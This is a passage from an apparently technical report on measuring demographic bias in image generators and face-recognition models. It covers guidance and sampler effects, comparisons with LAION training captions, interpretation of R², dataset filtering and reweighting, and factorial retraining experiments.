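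Guidance can also bring in another model's training data. In an older form of guidance, a separate classifier supplies $p(y \mid x)$. Kim and colleagues trained one classifier on the coloured digits and another on digits with the colour shares reversed, then used each to guide the same diffusion model. The two classifiers pushed the colours in opposite directions. An auditor who swapped them would correctly attribute the change in colours to guidance, even though the classifiers differed only in their training data.

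With more than two groups, the effects are harder to predict. Kim and colleagues sorted faces from Stable Diffusion 3 into four racial groups and measured how much of the racial mix changed between scales. The largest change averaged 20.2 points. For "author", the majority group's share grew while a minority's shrank, but for "singer" and "scientist" the majority's share fell.

### Steps and fresh noise

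*How I Met Your Bias* tested more of the sampler's settings, using small models trained on data with a known bias. In one set of face photographs, 95% of the young people were women and 95% of the old people were men. In another dataset, each digit usually had its own background colour. The researchers measured the share of generated pictures that followed the built-in pattern. With the same trained weights, this share was often lower than in the training data when guidance was weak or denoising steps were few, and higher when guidance was strong or steps were many.

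Guidance doesn't always favour the majority. In a version with ten digits and ten colours, 90% of the nines in the training data had a grey background, yet the grey nines disappeared under strong guidance. Grey is roughly the average of all the colours, and guidance pushes pictures away from the average. Truncation pulls pictures towards the average, so it should have the opposite effect.

In the small digit models, the number of steps mattered only if the sampler added fresh noise in the middle of the process. At the start the background colour was not yet set, and near the end it was already fixed. The researchers suggest that most paths from noise to picture lead to the common combination, so a random jump to another path will usually land on one that leads there.

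They also generated images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 from the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", using from 6 to 250 steps. The share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased. This sampler added no fresh noise, so random jumps can't be the explanation. The researchers' other hypothesis is that large steps cause early numerical errors that push some images off the usual path, and that later steps repair these images without returning them to that path.

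Sampling error is too small to explain the change. Even the smallest batch had 673 pictures, and if 1.3% of them showed women, the 95% interval would reach only about 2.5%. Labelling error is a more serious concern, because pictures made in very few steps are rougher. The labelling model's gender labels remained reliable when the researchers added noise to real photographs, but noisy photographs are not quite the same as rough generated pictures. However, the share of men continued to rise after the picture-quality score had levelled off, so roughness is unlikely to explain the whole change.

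The researchers didn't estimate the share of men among the lawyers in the training data, so 98.7% may be an amplified version of the bias in that data, or 94.9% may be a reduced one.

### Which setting shows what the model learned

One set of weights can produce several different shares. *How I Met Your Bias* proposes that the share the model learned is the one that would result from solving the denoising equation exactly. A sampler approaches that solution as the number of steps grows. By this standard, the lower bias at six steps is a numerical error that happens to favor women, and 98.7% is closer to what Stable Diffusion learned about lawyers at that guidance scale.

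This answer accounts for the steps but not for guidance, since an exact solution of the guided equation still includes the guidance. The natural choice of guidance scale is $w=1$, because the model is trained to approximate the distribution at that scale. But few people would use the model at such a low scale, because the pictures are often poor. Developers also train other models on guided pictures, and those models' weights already include the effect of guidance.

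In theory, the amount of fresh noise makes no difference to the final distribution, provided that the denoiser's predictions are exact and the steps are very small. In the digit experiments, more fresh noise meant more bias. If that difference persisted with ever smaller steps, it would have to come from errors in the denoiser. The weights alone would then not determine a single share, so the auditor would also have to name a sampler.

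An auditor can report two figures. One is the share at $w=1$, with the sampler named and enough steps that adding more no longer changes the share. The other is the share at the default settings, which is closer to what users see. Suppose women make up 30% of the surgeons in the invented generator's training data, 26% of the surgeons it draws at $w=1$, and 12% of those it draws at the default settings. The default settings then account for 14 of the 18 points between the data and the default output, leaving 4 points to be explained.

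## Comparing the images with the training data

Women make up 30% of the surgeons in the invented generator's training data. An auditor of a real model has to measure that share, which is possible only when the developer has said which pictures the model learned from. Early versions of Stable Diffusion meet this condition. They learned from parts of LAION-5B, a public list of more than 5.8 billion web pictures and their captions. For such a model, the auditor can:

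1. search the captions for a concept, such as "surgeon", and download the paired pictures;
2. label the people in them by the same rules as the people in the generated pictures;
3. keep the captions that resemble the prompt;
4. compare each group's share in the two sets.

### Collecting the pictures

LAION lists web addresses, and the pictures at those addresses disappear over time. Girrbach and colleagues collected the smaller LAION-400M in September 2022 and recovered 90.7% of it. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, tried about a million addresses from the larger collection and got pictures from only 46%. If news sites keep their pictures longer than shops do, the remaining pictures may differ in make-up from those the model was trained on.

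The auditor should also label each picture in the form used for training, after any cropping. *i1* (2026), a recipe for a fully open image generator, crops pictures before a program captions them, because a caption of the full picture may describe something that the crop removes. Cropping can also remove a person at the edge of the frame.

A caption search misses pictures of surgeons whose captions don't mention the job. In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) instead used CLIP to find LAION pictures that resembled a description of each occupation. They gathered 1.83 million pictures for 150 occupations and compared them with the output of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The gender skew was larger in the generated pictures for 56% of occupations, smaller for 22%, and within four points of the training pictures for the other 22%. But CLIP has its own gender associations. If it rates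 pictures of men as closer to "engineer", the search returns too many men, and the generator seems to add less bias than it does. The researchers set a low similarity threshold to limit this problem.

### Captions that name the rarer gender

Seshadri and colleagues found a problem that affects any comparison of this kind. For each of 62 occupations, they sampled 500 pictures from the English part of LAION-5B whose captions mention the occupation. They also had Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 generate 500 pictures for each of four prompts: "A photo of the face of" a person in that occupation, "A portrait photo of" one, and a photo of one "smiling" or "at work". In both sets they kept only pictures with a single face and a confident gender label from CLIP. Seven people checked 200 of the pictures, and CLIP's labels matched their majority judgment 98% of the time.

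Amplification averaged 12.57 points for version 1.4. It is again $|G-50|-|T-50|$, where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ is the percentage in the training pictures. However, when the researchers read the captions, they found that on average 59.5% of the captions for an occupation revealed the person's gender through a word, a pronoun or a first name, while the prompts never did.

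Captions for the pictures of mechanics also indicated gender more often when the picture showed a woman (68%) than when it showed a man (30%). Women were 17.6% of all the mechanics, so 1,000 pictures would include 176 women and 824 men. About 56 of the women and 577 of the men would have captions that don't mention gender, so women would make up about 9% of that group. For the face prompt, 1.6% of the images Version 1.4 generated showed women. That is 16 points below their share of all the training pictures of mechanics, but about 7 points below their share of those whose captions, like the prompt, don't mention gender.

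The likely reason is that people mention what they find unusual. They caption a picture of a male mechanic "mechanic" but a picture of a woman in the same job "female mechanic". Across the occupations, the more women the pictures showed, the less often the captions indicated that someone was female (a correlation of −0.458).

The paper's main example is the engineer, with women in 25% of the training pictures and 10% of the generated ones. Smith and colleagues cite these figures in their survey to illustrate amplification. But women are 40% of the engineers in training pictures whose captions indicate gender and 10% in those whose captions don't, so the model adds no bias compared with the second group. Most of the data is less favourable to the model than this example. In the paper's full tables, women were 10.6% of the engineers version 1.5 generated for the face prompt but at most 1.6%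 for the other three prompts, and version 1.4 generated at most 2.6% for any prompt.

Captions and prompts can also use a word in different senses. LAION's "presidents" include the heads of a business association and a basketball team's operations, but when the prompt asks for the face of a president, Stable Diffusion tends to draw a national leader. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model to turn each caption and prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and kept the 500 captions closest to each prompt. They avoided CLIP for this step so that the biases of Stable Diffusion's own text encoder wouldn't influence the choice. Matching lowered the measured amplification (in points) for every prompt:

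| Training captions used | Version 1.4, all prompts | Version 1.5, all prompts | Version 1.4, face prompt | Version 1.4, portrait prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Without gender indicators | 8.66 | 7.97 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Closest in meaning to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Closest, without gender indicators | 4.35 | 3.59 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

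For version 1.4, matching removes about two thirds of the average amplification. The reduction depends heavily on the prompt's wording, since half of the amplification remains for the portrait prompt and almost none for the face prompt. Some of the remainder may come from guidance or from differences in wording that the matching missed.

The averages leave out occupations whose skew reverses between the training data and the output. For version 1.4 and the face prompt, before any matching, this rule removes 14 of the 62 occupations. The share of women in those 14 changed by an average of 30 points between the two sets, compared with 12 points in the other 48. Surgeon is one of the 14. Women are 30.2% of the surgeons in the real training sample, almost the same as in the invented one, but 82.5% of those the model drew for the face prompt and 15.6% of those it drew for the portrait prompt.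 The same model therefore reverses the skew in the data with one prompt and amplifies it with the other, and only the amplification counts towards the average.

The rule depends on $T$, so the auditor's choice of captions can also change which occupations are in the average. This change may account for some of the fall from 12.57 to 4.35.

### Using the captions as prompts

Seshadri and colleagues also tried the reverse, changing the prompts to match the captions. They gave version 1.4 the original training captions word for word and generated ten pictures from each. Amplification fell to 0.68 points.

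A little probability explains why this test differs so much from the original comparison. Let $q(c)$ be the proportion of an occupation's training pictures that have caption $c$, and let $P(\text{woman}\mid c)$ be the share of women in pictures with that caption. Then

$$T = \sum_c q(c)\,P(\text{woman}\mid c).$$

$T$ is an average over all the captions, but a neutral prompt resembles only some of them. If the share for those captions differs from the average, even a model that had learned the right share for every caption would produce $G \neq T$. If the auditor prompts with the captions themselves, the model's output is an average over the same $q(c)$, and such a model would reproduce $T$.

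The overall amplification of 0.68 points is easier to achieve than it looks, because some captions indicate gender. For those captions, the model drew the indicated gender 98.41% of the time, which shows that it follows instructions, not what it draws by default. For captions without gender indicators, amplification was 2.05 points, and even these captions can contain clues, such as "bearded", that an auditor's prompt would not. Both amplification figures are small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

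### Does matching explain the amplification or define it away?

People who ask for an engineer don't add "female" to match the captions. They see 10% women from a model whose training pictures of engineers were 25% women, yet the matched comparison shows no amplification. At an absurd extreme of matching, an auditor could discard captions until the remaining pictures had the same share of women as the output, which would make the amplification zero by construction.

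Seshadri and colleagues avoided this circularity by selecting captions from their text alone, without looking at who was in the pictures. But they acknowledge that the language model that measures closeness can have its own biases. If the model places captions about men closer to "a photo of the face of an engineer", this lowers $T$ for male-dominated jobs and hides some amplification.

Real prompts also tend to be longer than the auditor's. *A photo of the face of an engineer* is eight words long, while the most common length among Stable Diffusion users was around 20 to 50 words, according to *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024). *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) found that prompts were much longer than web searches and differed considerably from training captions. So neither the captions nor the auditor's short prompts represent what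 people type. It would be better to take real prompts that mention the occupation from a log, remove any that state a gender, and match the captions to the rest.

Matching is best understood as a way to explain the gap between the data and the output. Without matching, the generated images are on average 12.57 points more skewed than the training data, and anyone who uses the model with such prompts will encounter that difference. With matching, the gap is 4.35 points, which measures how far the model departs from the training images most relevant to the prompt. The 8.22-point difference between the two figures comes mainly from how people write captions. Captions are part of the training data, so this portion of the "amplification" probably comes from the data.

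This affects the remedy because a developer who adds thousands of pictures with the caption "female engineer" raises the share of women in the dataset, but may hardly change what the model draws for "engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people use. If the new captions said "engineer" for women and men alike, the pictures of women would also become training examples for the neutral word. They didn't retrain a model on such captions, so the effect of rewriting is still a prediction.

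### Who is in LAION

The overall demographic make-up of a dataset is easier to measure than the make-up of the surgeons pictured in it, but less useful. Girrbach and colleagues ran a person detector on LAION-400M, which drew 276.8 million boxes around people. They dropped boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because gender labels become unreliable at that size, and labelled the remaining 199.9 million. About 42% showed men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed, so men were about 55% of the people with a clear label.

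Dominguez-Catena and colleagues examined 79,902 faces from LAION-5B. The classifier FairFace labelled 57–61% of them as men, depending on the language of the captions. Another classifier, DeepFace, labelled more than 70% of the same faces as men, so the gap comes from the classifiers. DeepFace also undercounted women in generated pictures. An auditor who relied on one classifier could misjudge the share of men in the training data by ten percentage points or more.

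Both studies found that white people were by far the largest group, at 50–60% of the faces in LAION-5B. In LAION-400M they were about 28% of all the boxes, four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. But more than half of the boxes had no usable race label, so white people made up over half of the boxes with one.

A dataset that is 55% male can't by itself explain a model that draws 97% of engineers as men. The model must also have learned which words accompany men and which accompany women. Girrbach and colleagues examined pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. Relative to their overall shares, men were 57% more common in these pictures, Black people 51% more common and Middle Eastern people 206% more common, while White and East Asian people were each 22% less common. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that in FairFace's labels, women were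 overrepresented among people under 30 and men among those over 30, so a generator that draws young women and older men may be copying its data. But they caution that an imbalance in a dataset doesn't translate simply into bias in a model.

### How well the data predict the model

With labels for all of LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues could test the link between data and model for thousands of words. From two published lists of social categories, which include jobs, roles and descriptions of people, they kept the words that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. This left 2,261 words from one list and 356 from the other. For each word, they took the images whose captions contain it, kept those that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women.

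They compared these shares with the bias in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M itself and in pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. They measured CLIP's bias for a word as the difference between the word's average similarity to pictures of women and to pictures of men, divided by the standard deviation of all those similarities. For Stable Diffusion, they generated pictures for each word until they had 100 showing one clearly gendered person or had made 500 attempts, then calculated the share of women.

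They report the strength of the relationship as $R^2$. Let $d_c$ be the share of women in the data for word $c$, $g_c$ the model's bias for that word, $\bar g$ the average bias, and $a + b\,d_c$ the best-fitting straight line. Then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c (g_c - a - b\,d_c)^2}{\sum_c (g_c - \bar g)^2}.$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means every word lies exactly on the line, and 0 means the line predicts no better than the average. $R^2$ for one CLIP model with the larger word list was 0.71 when the test pictures came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 when they came from two other sources. It was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. The smaller list gave weaker results for CLIP, probably because it has more general words, such as adjectives, that often describe things other than people. Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised $R^2$ by only 0.01 to 0.03.

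Girrbach and colleagues conclude that counts of which words appear with which gender predict 60–70% of the gender bias in these models. It is tempting to read this as "60–70% of the bias comes from the data", but $R^2$ measures how well the data predict *differences between words*. The slope $b$ and the constant $a$ can take any value. Suppose a generator follows the rule

$$g = 2d - 50.$$

If a generator doubled each word's distance from an even split, words with 45%, 40% and 30% women in the training data would have 40%, 30% and 10% in the output. $R^2$ would still be exactly 1. It would also be 1 if the share of women were 20 percentage points lower in the output for every word.

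The same pattern appears in real figures. Fitting a line to Seshadri and colleagues' unmatched results for version 1.4 and the face prompt, with all 62 occupations included, gives an $R^2$ of about 0.66, close to Girrbach and colleagues' 0.63 for the same model. The slope is about 1.25, so a difference of 10 points between two occupations in the training data becomes about 12.5 points in the output. The data predict the output fairly well, but the output is more skewed. An auditor who reports $R^2$ should therefore report the slope and the constant too. For CLIP, the slope and constant can't measure amplification either, because CLIP's bias is measured as a difference in similarity and the data's as a percentage of women.

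A high $R^2$ can't rule out a shared cause either. Naik and Nushi found a correlation of 0.84 between DALL-E 2's pictures and American workforce statistics, which gives an $R^2$ of about 0.71. That is higher than the figure for Stable Diffusion and LAION-400M, but it doesn't show that DALL-E 2 learned from labour statistics. Real jobs, web pictures and generated pictures share many patterns, so almost any source that reflects those patterns will predict a generator's output.

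An auditor could test whether LAION-400M predicts more than such common patterns by repeating the calculation with a generator trained on other data. If $R^2$ were just as high, the result for Stable Diffusion would be weak evidence that LAION in particular caused the model's skew.

The results on race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white. The 60–70% figure therefore applies only to gender.

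### Which dataset is the right one

Neither version of Stable Diffusion in this test was trained on LAION-400M. Girrbach and colleagues used that dataset as a stand-in for LAION-5B because they expected the two to contain a similar mix of concepts. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the first version was trained on the English part of LAION-5B and then on its high-resolution pictures. For version 1.4, training continued on subsets that a program had selected for their looks. Of the 1.17 million training steps behind version 1.4, about 63% used these "aesthetic" subsets and only 20% used the full English collection that Seshadri and colleagues searched.

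*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examines the program whose scores were used to select the pictures. The program learned mainly from the ratings of English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Pictures whose captions mention women were more likely than chance to score at least 6.5, and those whose captions mention men were less likely. If the same holds at the lower cut-off of about 5 that Stable Diffusion's developers used, captions that mention women made up a larger share of the training data than a search of the full collection suggests. The true amplification in male-dominated jobs could then be greater than 12.57 points. But matching discards captions that mention women, so it is unclear whether the matched figure of 4.35 points would change.

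Versions 1.1 and 1.4 had almost the same $R^2$, although only version 1.4 trained on the aesthetic subsets. This suggests that selecting images for aesthetics didn't greatly change which words go with which gender. It could still have raised the share of women for every word by a similar amount, because $R^2$ doesn't measure that kind of shift.

Stable Diffusion's text encoder is a CLIP model from OpenAI, which has never published the model's training images and captions. CompVis kept this encoder fixed, so its associations came from outside LAION. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the encoder's influence from the rest. A comparison with LAION alone will count the encoder's bias as something the generator added, even if that bias came from another set of web images. Girrbach and colleagues avoid this problem by studying CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, but their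 results concern associations between words and images, not the people in generated images.

Outsiders can't make the comparison for most newer generators. Taylor and colleagues note that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large describe its training data only as a wide variety, "including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". An auditor who wants a recent example could use an open recipe such as *i1*, whose captions come from a vision-language model. Such captions may change the matching problem. If the captions include everyone's gender, almost none will resemble a gender-neutral prompt, and the few that do may describe people whose faces are hidden.

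## Retraining with different data or a different training method

Seshadri and colleagues predicted that rewriting the training captions would change how often a generator draws women as engineers. Testing this requires retraining the generator, which is slow and expensive but is the most direct way to measure how a model's data or training method affects a demographic skew.

Comparing finished models can't replace retraining, because the models differ in too many ways. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found a noticeable gender bias in two Stable Diffusion models and more balanced images from a third model, Emu. The comparison can't show whether the data or the architecture caused the difference. OpenAI had disclosed neither for the fourth model, DALL-E.

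### Crossing datasets with training methods

In a factorial experiment, the auditor trains a model on every combination of the factors being tested. For the invented surgeon generator, the auditor could use two datasets, the original and one with equal numbers of women and men among the surgeons, and two training methods. That gives four combinations, and training each one five times with different random seeds takes 20 runs. Everything else stays fixed, including the text encoder, prompts, attribute classifier and sampler settings, since *How I Met Your Bias* found that sampler settings can change a skew without retraining.

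| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Two datasets, original method | How much would new data change the current model? |
| Two methods, original data | How much could a developer gain without new data? |
| Effect of the data under each method | Does the benefit of new data depend on the method? |
| Runs that differ only in their seed | How much does the skew vary by chance? |

The seed determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the pictures. Suppose the share of women among the surgeons varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the auditor trains one model on each dataset, chance gives the difference between them a standard deviation of $4\sqrt{2}$, or 5.7 points. A difference of 10 points could then easily be luck. With $n$ runs of each combination and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between seeds, the standard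 deviations are

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}\ \text{ for the effect of the data,}\qquad \sigma\sqrt{4/n}\ \text{ for the difference between two such effects.}$$

Five runs reduce the 5.7 points to 2.5. Testing whether the effect of the data depends on the method takes twice as many runs for the same precision, because that comparison involves all four combinations of data and method. Generating more pictures from each model doesn't solve the problem, because the pictures still come from the same few training runs.

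Balancing a dataset usually means removing pictures, so the balanced dataset is smaller than the original. To separate the effect of balance from the effect of having less data, the auditor needs a third dataset, made by randomly cutting the original to the size of the balanced one.

### How a safety filter removed women

*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes a two-run version of this experiment by OpenAI. Before training DALL·E 2, the company used classifiers to remove sexual and violent images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. It set them to catch as many of these images as possible, accepting many false alarms, and they removed about 5% of the data. To check the result, OpenAI trained two versions of another generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model tended to draw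 more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men.

The captions suggested a reason, because filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in them by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI thought the original data might show women in sexualised contexts more often and that the classifiers might be biased too.

However, these percentages are too small to explain the CEO pictures. Suppose women were 20% of the CEOs in the full data and the filter removed women and men at those rates. The share of women would fall only to

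$$\frac{20 \times 0.86}{20 \times 0.86 + 80 \times 0.94} = 18.6\%.$$

The filter may have removed a much larger share of female CEOs than of women in general, or the generator may have exaggerated a small change in its data. The effect could also be due to chance, because OpenAI mentions no repeated runs. OpenAI also doesn't report how many men and women appeared in the pictures, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was.

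OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some pictures more weight in training. It trained a classifier on equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered sets to estimate which set a picture $x$ came from. The weight of the picture is

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)} = \frac{p_U(x)}{p_F(x)},$$

where $p_U$ and $p_F$ are the probabilities of drawing $x$ from each set. If the classifier is 80% sure that a picture came from the unfiltered set, the picture gets a weight of 4. Multiplying each picture's training error $L(x)$ by its weight makes the average over the filtered set match the average over the full one:

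$$\sum_x p_F(x)\,w(x)\,L(x) = \sum_x p_U(x)\,L(x).$$

This equation can't hold for pictures that the filter removed, because weighting can't restore them. OpenAI therefore used a deliberately simple classifier that recognised broad types of picture. It could then give more weight to an acceptable photograph of a woman because the photograph resembled some of the removed ones.

With the weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their levels in the full data. OpenAI then continued training the filtered model with these weights, and the model's pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered model. This removed the bias that the filter had added, but the weights were meant to match the original dataset, so the unfiltered model's tendency to show CEOs as men remained.

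For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation. OpenAI says the change reduced the model's bias against generating women, but doesn't report by how much.

### Balanced labels, unbalanced pictures

OpenAI was trying to restore a dataset's original balance, but Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tried to create a better balance for recognition models. They trained the models to identify objects in the COCO photo collection and actions in the imSitu collection. They then trained a second program, the attacker, to guess from the list of objects or actions alone whether each picture showed a man or a woman. They call the attacker's success rate leakage, and random guessing would give 50%.

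The correct labels for COCO gave a leakage of 67.7%, because some objects appear more often with one gender. The model's outputs gave 70.5%. To measure amplification, the researchers added random errors to the correct labels until their accuracy matched the model's, which lowered the labels' leakage to 60.5%. The amplification is the difference between the model's leakage and this lower value, which is 9.9 points.

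The researchers then discarded pictures until each label appeared about equally often with men and women. They also tried a different training method, adversarial training, in which another network tries to guess gender from the recognition model's internal numbers. The recognition model is penalised whenever the guesses succeed. Together, the two changes give a small factorial experiment on each collection:

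| Training data | Method | COCO leakage | COCO amplification | imSitu leakage | imSitu amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 70.5% | 9.9 points | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| Balanced | Standard | 63.2% | 10.4 points | 74.8% | 21.6 points |
| Original | Adversarial | 64.9% | 4.6 points | 62.7% | 6.6 points |
| Balanced | Adversarial | 54.9% | 2.5 points | 57.5% | 4.6 points |

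Balancing the data didn't reduce amplification with standard training, but it reduced amplification by about 2 points in both collections with adversarial training. An auditor who tested balancing only with standard training would have concluded that it had no effect.

The paper's title refers to amplification, which is the difference between the model's leakage and the labels' leakage. Balancing looks better when judged by the model's leakage alone. In COCO, balancing reduced the model's leakage by 7.2 points, more than a third of the excess over guessing. The labels also leaked much less after balancing, so amplification stayed the same. In imSitu, balancing had little effect on either measure, and the model's leakage fell by only 2.1 points.

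Wang and colleagues suspect that the models rely on things nobody labelled. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children often appear in the cooking pictures and, across the dataset, appear more often with women than with men. A model that associates children with cooking will then predict "cooking" too often for women. COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object, so most of what is in its pictures can't be balanced between men and women.

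The experiment also doesn't rule out other explanations. Balancing shrank the COCO training set from 22,826 pictures to 6,156, and the researchers didn't train a model on a random sample of the same size from the original set for comparison. All the models started from weights trained on ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs that the researchers didn't balance.

### Equal numbers of faces

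Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, came closer to the full factorial design. They trained each face-recognition model on one of their dataset's four racial categories (African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian). They crossed these four training sets with four methods, which differed mainly in their training objective, and ran each combination five times, for 80 models in all. They then tested each model on matching pairs of photographs of the same person and telling apart pairs of different people, with 6,000 pairs for each category.

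Subtracting each model's accuracy on African pairs from its accuracy on Caucasian pairs gives the following gaps, in percentage points:

| Training faces | ArcFace | CenterLoss | SphereFace | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | −3.1 | 1.1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Asian | 10.1 | 7.6 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| Indian | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| Caucasian | 17.6 | 14.7 | 18.8 | 16.9 |

Changing the training faces moves the gap by 14 to 21 points, depending on the method, while changing the method moves it by at most 4.2 points. Gwilliam and colleagues conclude that data is clearly the determining factor, and they are right for these 16 combinations. But the training sets are as different as possible, while the methods are similar and share the same network layout. An experiment with slightly different mixtures of faces and radically different networks could find that the method matters more.

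The researchers also trained ArcFace models on 89 mixtures of the four categories, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. They measured unfairness as the variance in accuracy across the four categories. The variance was 13.5 when the categories had equal shares, but 8.2 when 30% of the faces were African and about 23% came from each of the other categories. Average accuracy was still about 75%. They therefore argue that a balanced training set isn't always the fairest.

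The evidence for this comparison is weak because the results give only one figure per mixture and don't show how much it varies between seeds. Replacing 83 of the African people in the 30% mixture with Asian people raises the variance from 8.2 to 11.9, which looks more like chance than an effect of 83 people. The 22 mixtures closest to equal shares are spread evenly around that point, and their variances average 11.4. If fairness changes smoothly with the mixture, the true variance for equal shares should be close to that average, so the measured 13.5 was probably high by chance. The repeated experiment in the table is better evidence that African faces were especially useful in training.

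Photographs can also differ between groups with equal counts. Asian and Indian faces tend to fill more of the picture in the training data than in the test data, while African and Caucasian faces are of similar size in both. This may help explain why ArcFace models trained on Caucasian faces were right for more Asian pairs (76.4%) than those trained on Asian faces (71.8%).

Adding data can mean adding photographs of people already in the training set or adding new people. The researchers started with 2,500 people per category and ten photographs of each. They then added 12,500 photographs of one category, either five more of each existing person or ten each of 1,250 new people. Adding photographs of existing people improved accuracy more in all but one combination of training and test category. A claim that doubling the photographs of darker-skinned people would halve an error gap should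 therefore state how many people those photographs show.

### Balancing a billion captioned pictures

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tested balancing on a much larger scale, with more than 150 models of CLIP, the text encoder in many image generators. The researchers distinguish two kinds of bias in data. Representation bias is a difference between a group's overall share and its target. Association bias is a difference in how often a label, such as an occupation, appears with each group:

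$$\big|P(\text{surgeon}\mid\text{woman}) - P(\text{surgeon}\mid\text{man})\big|.$$

The researchers trained each model on a billion image-text pairs, using one of three versions of the data. The first was the original. The second had equal numbers of men and women and no correlation between gender and occupation. The third also removed correlations between gender and "proxies" such as computers and briefcases, to stop the model from linking men to an occupation through its equipment. The researchers also varied the size of the network and of its embeddings, and used three seeds for each setting.

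Balancing the data reduced both kinds of bias in the models. Adding the proxies further reduced representation bias but strengthened the association between gender and occupations. The researchers think this happened because the data couldn't satisfy both the original requirements and the extra ones at once.

They also switched datasets partway through training. A model's overall preference for men or women depended heavily on the data used last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Its associations with occupations depended on how much of the training used balanced data, whether that came first or last. Fine-tuning a finished model on balanced data to save money could therefore show an auditor the effect on the overall share of women, but would probably understate the effect of full retraining on images of surgeons.

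Finally, the researchers trained SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, on ten billion examples with and without balancing. They showed it one picture of a man and one of a woman, and asked which person had a given occupation. They then measured how much more often it chose one gender than the other, and reported the largest gap for any occupation:

| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data | Reduction |
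|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points | 23% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points | 12% |
| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points | 28% |

Most of the largest gap therefore remained. This balanced dataset included the proxies, which had made occupational associations worse in the CLIP models, so a version without them might have done better. Errors in labelling gender and occupation could also have left some correlation between the two in the data.

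A more recent experiment on generators also found that equal numbers were not enough. *Debiasing Diffusion Model* (2025) retrained two versions of Stable Diffusion with different combinations of the ratio of men to women in the data and the strength of an extra term in the training objective. With equal numbers of men and women and no extra term, both versions still showed considerable bias, which the paper attributes to their earlier training. Adding the term reduced the bias substantially. Because both versions had already learned from a skewed collection, the experiment can't show what would happen if a model learned from balanced data from the beginning.

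### Keeping the faces and changing the network

In the 2020 argument about PULSE, LeCun argued that choosing one standard network architecture over another doesn't favour any kind of person. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) tested nearly the same idea in face recognition. They trained 29 architectures in 355 runs, with three training objectives and various learning rates and optimisers (the rules for updating the weights). For training data, they used subsets of two face collections, CelebA and VGGFace2, balanced between men and women.

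A good model places photographs of the same person close together. For each photograph, the researchers counted how many photographs of other people the model placed closer to it than another photograph of the same person. A count of zero is a correct match. They averaged the counts separately for men and women and called the difference between the averages rank disparity.

Disparity varied widely. Among models with an error rate below 30%, it was only weakly correlated with error (0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2), so the most accurate network was not necessarily a fair one. This is good evidence against LeCun's claim, at least for face recognition.

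The experiment doesn't establish Dooley and colleagues' stronger conclusion, that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves", because equal numbers of men and women don't guarantee equally difficult photographs. If long hair hides more of women's faces, for example, a network that recognizes partly hidden faces well will have a smaller disparity, but the data still contribute to it. The researchers also cite an earlier finding that untrained face-recognition networks show similar bias. That bias can't come from training data, but the photographs used to test the networks may still be harder for one group.

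The random seed can also affect how fair a model appears. The 355 runs include about 12 per architecture, roughly one for each combination of settings. When the researchers retrained the best models with three seeds, the results varied greatly for some architectures, such as VoVNet and DenseNet. A single run could make one of these architectures look much fairer or less fair than it usually is.

The same study contains a striking example of a change in data whose effect depends on the network. An earlier technique tries to make a model fairer by deliberately mislabelling some training pictures of the group it recognises better. Dooley and colleagues applied it to several networks on CelebA, including three related ones that they had found with an automated search:

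| Network | Disparity, original labels | Disparity, altered labels | Error, original labels | Error, altered labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC_000 | 2.18 | 0.03 | 3.25% | 5.20% |
| SMAC_010 | 2.27 | 5.46 | 4.14% | 12.27% |
| SMAC_680 | 1.96 | 4.50 | 3.22% | 12.42% |
| ArcFace | 4.60 | 2.70 | 11.30% | 13.56% |

The altered labels almost eliminated the disparity in one network and more than doubled it in two others. These figures don't include the variation between random seeds, and the large rise in error for two networks suggests that their training went badly. The difference between networks may therefore be partly due to chance, but it shows that testing a change in data on a single network is risky.

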